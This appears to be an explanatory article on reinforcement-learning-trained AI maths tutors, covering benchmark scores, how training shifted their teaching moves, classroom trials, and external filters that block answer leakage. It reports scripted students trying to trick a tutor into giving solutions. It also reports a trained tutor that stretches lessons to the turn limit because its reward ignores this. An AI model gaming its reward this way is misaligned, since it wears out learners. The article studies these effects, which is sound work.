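
| Tutor and prompt | Supports when needed | Pushes when appropriate | Avoids over-help | Reasoning tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 970 |
| EDUARDO-27B, plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 369 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with rubric | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1,099 |
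| EDUARDO-27B, with rubric | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with rubric | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 774 |

With the plain prompt, training closed most of the gap between the 27B model's original performance and what it could already do when given the rubric. Training therefore seems largely to have changed the model's default behavior, and the change held with a student and a judge that weren't used in training. The trained model's small lead over Claude on avoiding over-help could be chance, since the test covered only 100 moments. When both models had the rubric, Claude was clearly better at pushing students to think harder.

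The trained model also solved maths problems as accurately as it had before training, unlike some TutorRL tutors. Its accuracy held even though its developers had switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The drop in reasoning from about 970 tokens per turn to 155 is harder to explain. The reward reduces gains only when reasoning exceeds 512 tokens, so it doesn't directly encourage cutting reasoning below that. Macina and colleagues suggest that working out the solution privately doesn't increase a tutor's reward when that reward depends on how well the student solves another problem. Results from the 4B versions give this explanation mixed support. On recorded dialogues, the tutor used 776 reasoning tokens per turn when trained on the original problem and 456 with the full method, but only 345 without the checks.

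Shorter replies suit a student who is waiting for an answer, but the tutor still has to get the mathematics right. Gemini's rating of the 27B model's factual accuracy fell from 4.77 to 4.56 out of 5 in full dialogues and barely changed in single replies. Nobody has tested whether the shorter reasoning caused the fall.

### A tutor that never leaves the student alone

The reward doesn't specify a teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's behaviour show what the training favoured. Macina and colleagues sorted the 27B model's TutorMoments messages into 13 kinds of move. After training, explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of moves, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests to justify an answer from 9.0% to 21.8%.

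In one scenario, a student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. Katie's went up by 2 each time, and Tom's doubled. The original model explained the difference and told the student which option to choose. The trained model asked what the key difference was, and the student explained it.

The tutor's requests for independent work fell to zero. After a student solves the shirt problem, a teacher might assign the coat problem and say nothing until the student finishes. This prepares the student to manage without help, but the benefit may appear only several problems later. EDUARDO's reward covers one lesson on one problem, followed by a test that the student takes alone anyway, so the tutor gains no reward by stepping back sooner.

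The lessons also became longer. In the training environment, the average number of tutor turns rose from 7.1 to 9.5. The original 27B model ended 82% of its dialogues itself, but the trained one ended only 53%, and the rest ran to the turn limit. Llama doesn't get bored or annoyed, so asking another question doesn't lower the tutor's reward unless the student does worse on the test.

Macina and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen language model lacks a human learner's working memory, emotions and developing misconceptions, and that a tutor may learn to handle one model's particular mistakes. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, comparisons have found that simulated students differ from real learners in their errors, how they take part in a conversation and how they learn. A tutor could do well with all its simulated students and still be tiring or ineffective with a person.

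### Trials with people

No study found so far has tested whether real students learn from EDUARDO, TutorRL or a similar reward-trained tutor. Such evidence is scarce for AI tutors in general. Of the 88 studies reviewed in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, 15 optimized a model for tutoring and 10 measured human learning. Only one met the review's strict standard for learning that transferred to new material or lasted.

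*StudentSim* (2026) trained a chess tutor with GRPO, using a simulated student to supply the reward. Human chess experts rated this tutor above one without reinforcement learning and above one whose reward came from GPT-5.4 playing the student. The study comes close to testing a student on a new problem, but expert ratings do not show that a beginner would play better after the tutoring.

The most relevant classroom trial used LearnLM, Google's teaching version of Gemini. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi report on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil answered a question wrongly, the platform gave a written hint or opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor could approve, edit or replace LearnLM's messages.

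| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Retrying the same question is like TutorRL's test, while testing on the next topic is closer to EDUARDO's, though further from the original problem. Tutoring beat written hints by more than 25 points when students retried the same question, but by only 5 to 10 points on the next topic. A reward based on retrying the same question could greatly overstate how much a student has learned.

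LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so it may be due to chance. The trial also didn't include ordinary Gemini, so it can't show what the fine-tuning added. *Teaching with Gemini* reports that Gemini's Guided Learning feature raised the maths results of 1,763 students in Sierra Leone by 0.258 standard deviations. This larger trial tested a finished product, so it can't show what the fine-tuning added either.

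The supervising tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages. The most common reason, in 44% of the edits, was to adjust the pace before the pupil lost patience. One tutor described LearnLM asking pupils to explore an answer further when they had already found it and wanted to move on. EDUARDO's long dialogues could cause the same problem, and nothing in its reward discourages this.

Reinforcement learning has helped real students by choosing what they practise. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung and colleagues kept the tutor the same and used an algorithm to select the next problem. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students learned Python with a tutor designed not to give away answers. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, and the other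 half got problems matched to their progress and did better on the final exam. The trial lasted five months, long enough for the choice of one problem to help a student several problems later. EDUARDO's reward cannot capture that delayed benefit.

Being told the answer may also harm real students in a way that it doesn't harm Llama. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school students. Students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice than students who never had one, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that guided students instead of answering kept the improvement in practice and removed the harm. If a simulated student also learned less when told the answer, as these students apparently did, rewarding the tutor for the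 student's gain would in itself penalize giving the answer.

In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), explaining a student's errors did not reliably work better than showing the correct answer. A tutor that asked guiding questions after each error did improve students' learning of the skills they practised, but those students spent nearly twice as long practising, which may explain part of the benefit.

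### Withholding enforced outside the model

Developers can also keep the answer from reaching the student without changing the model's habit. Pisan built such a system for two university courses on data structures. It ranks help on an eight-step scale from encouragement to the complete program, with a leading question and a worked example of another problem in between. Before each reply, ordinary code uses the student's record to set the highest step allowed. The code never reads the student's message, so a student can't argue for a higher limit.

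A language model then writes the reply. A second program removes solution code, and a separate model checks risky replies and can send them back for rewriting. As a student masters a topic, the limit falls and the tutor gives less help. EDUARDO's training eliminated requests for independent work, but here the developer can write rules that gradually reduce help.

Pisan tested the system with scripted students who pleaded for the answer or tried to trick the tutor into giving it. About 77% of replies stayed within the limit in the first run (corrected for a measurement fault), and all did in the last. The share of honest requests for help that led to a rewritten reply fell from 43% to zero. But each run had only about two dozen student messages, and no real students took part. Pisan had also adjusted the system after seeing failures on the same scripts, so it may do less well with new messages.

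In some of the late failures, the tutor wrote no code but named the exact bug, such as a "less than or equal" that should have been "less than", so the student only had to change one character. A program that searches for code can't catch these failures.

Blocking replies can also leave the student with little help. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, applied a strict filter to 599 replies written by Gemini 3.5. At least two of three judge models found leakage in 181 replies before filtering and in none afterwards, but the filter had replaced 581 replies with prepared text. The average helpfulness rating fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2.

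Even the zero is doubtful, because in a separate check by three human raters, the panel's majority vote caught only about a tenth of the replies that most of the raters considered leaks.

An outside filter works with any model, including one that final-answer training has made quicker to give answers, and a teacher can switch it off when a student needs a full explanation. But the filter can only reject poor replies, and the model still has to write better ones. EDUARDO makes good questions more likely, but its best tutor still gives away the solution in about one dialogue in eleven. A developer could combine the two, and a tutor that rarely gives away solutions should need far fewer replacements than Kadir's filter made.

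Pisan plans a trial to compare students who use no tutor, the guarded tutor, or a version that a teacher has allowed to explain solutions. Two weeks after the unit, the students would take a test without the tutor.
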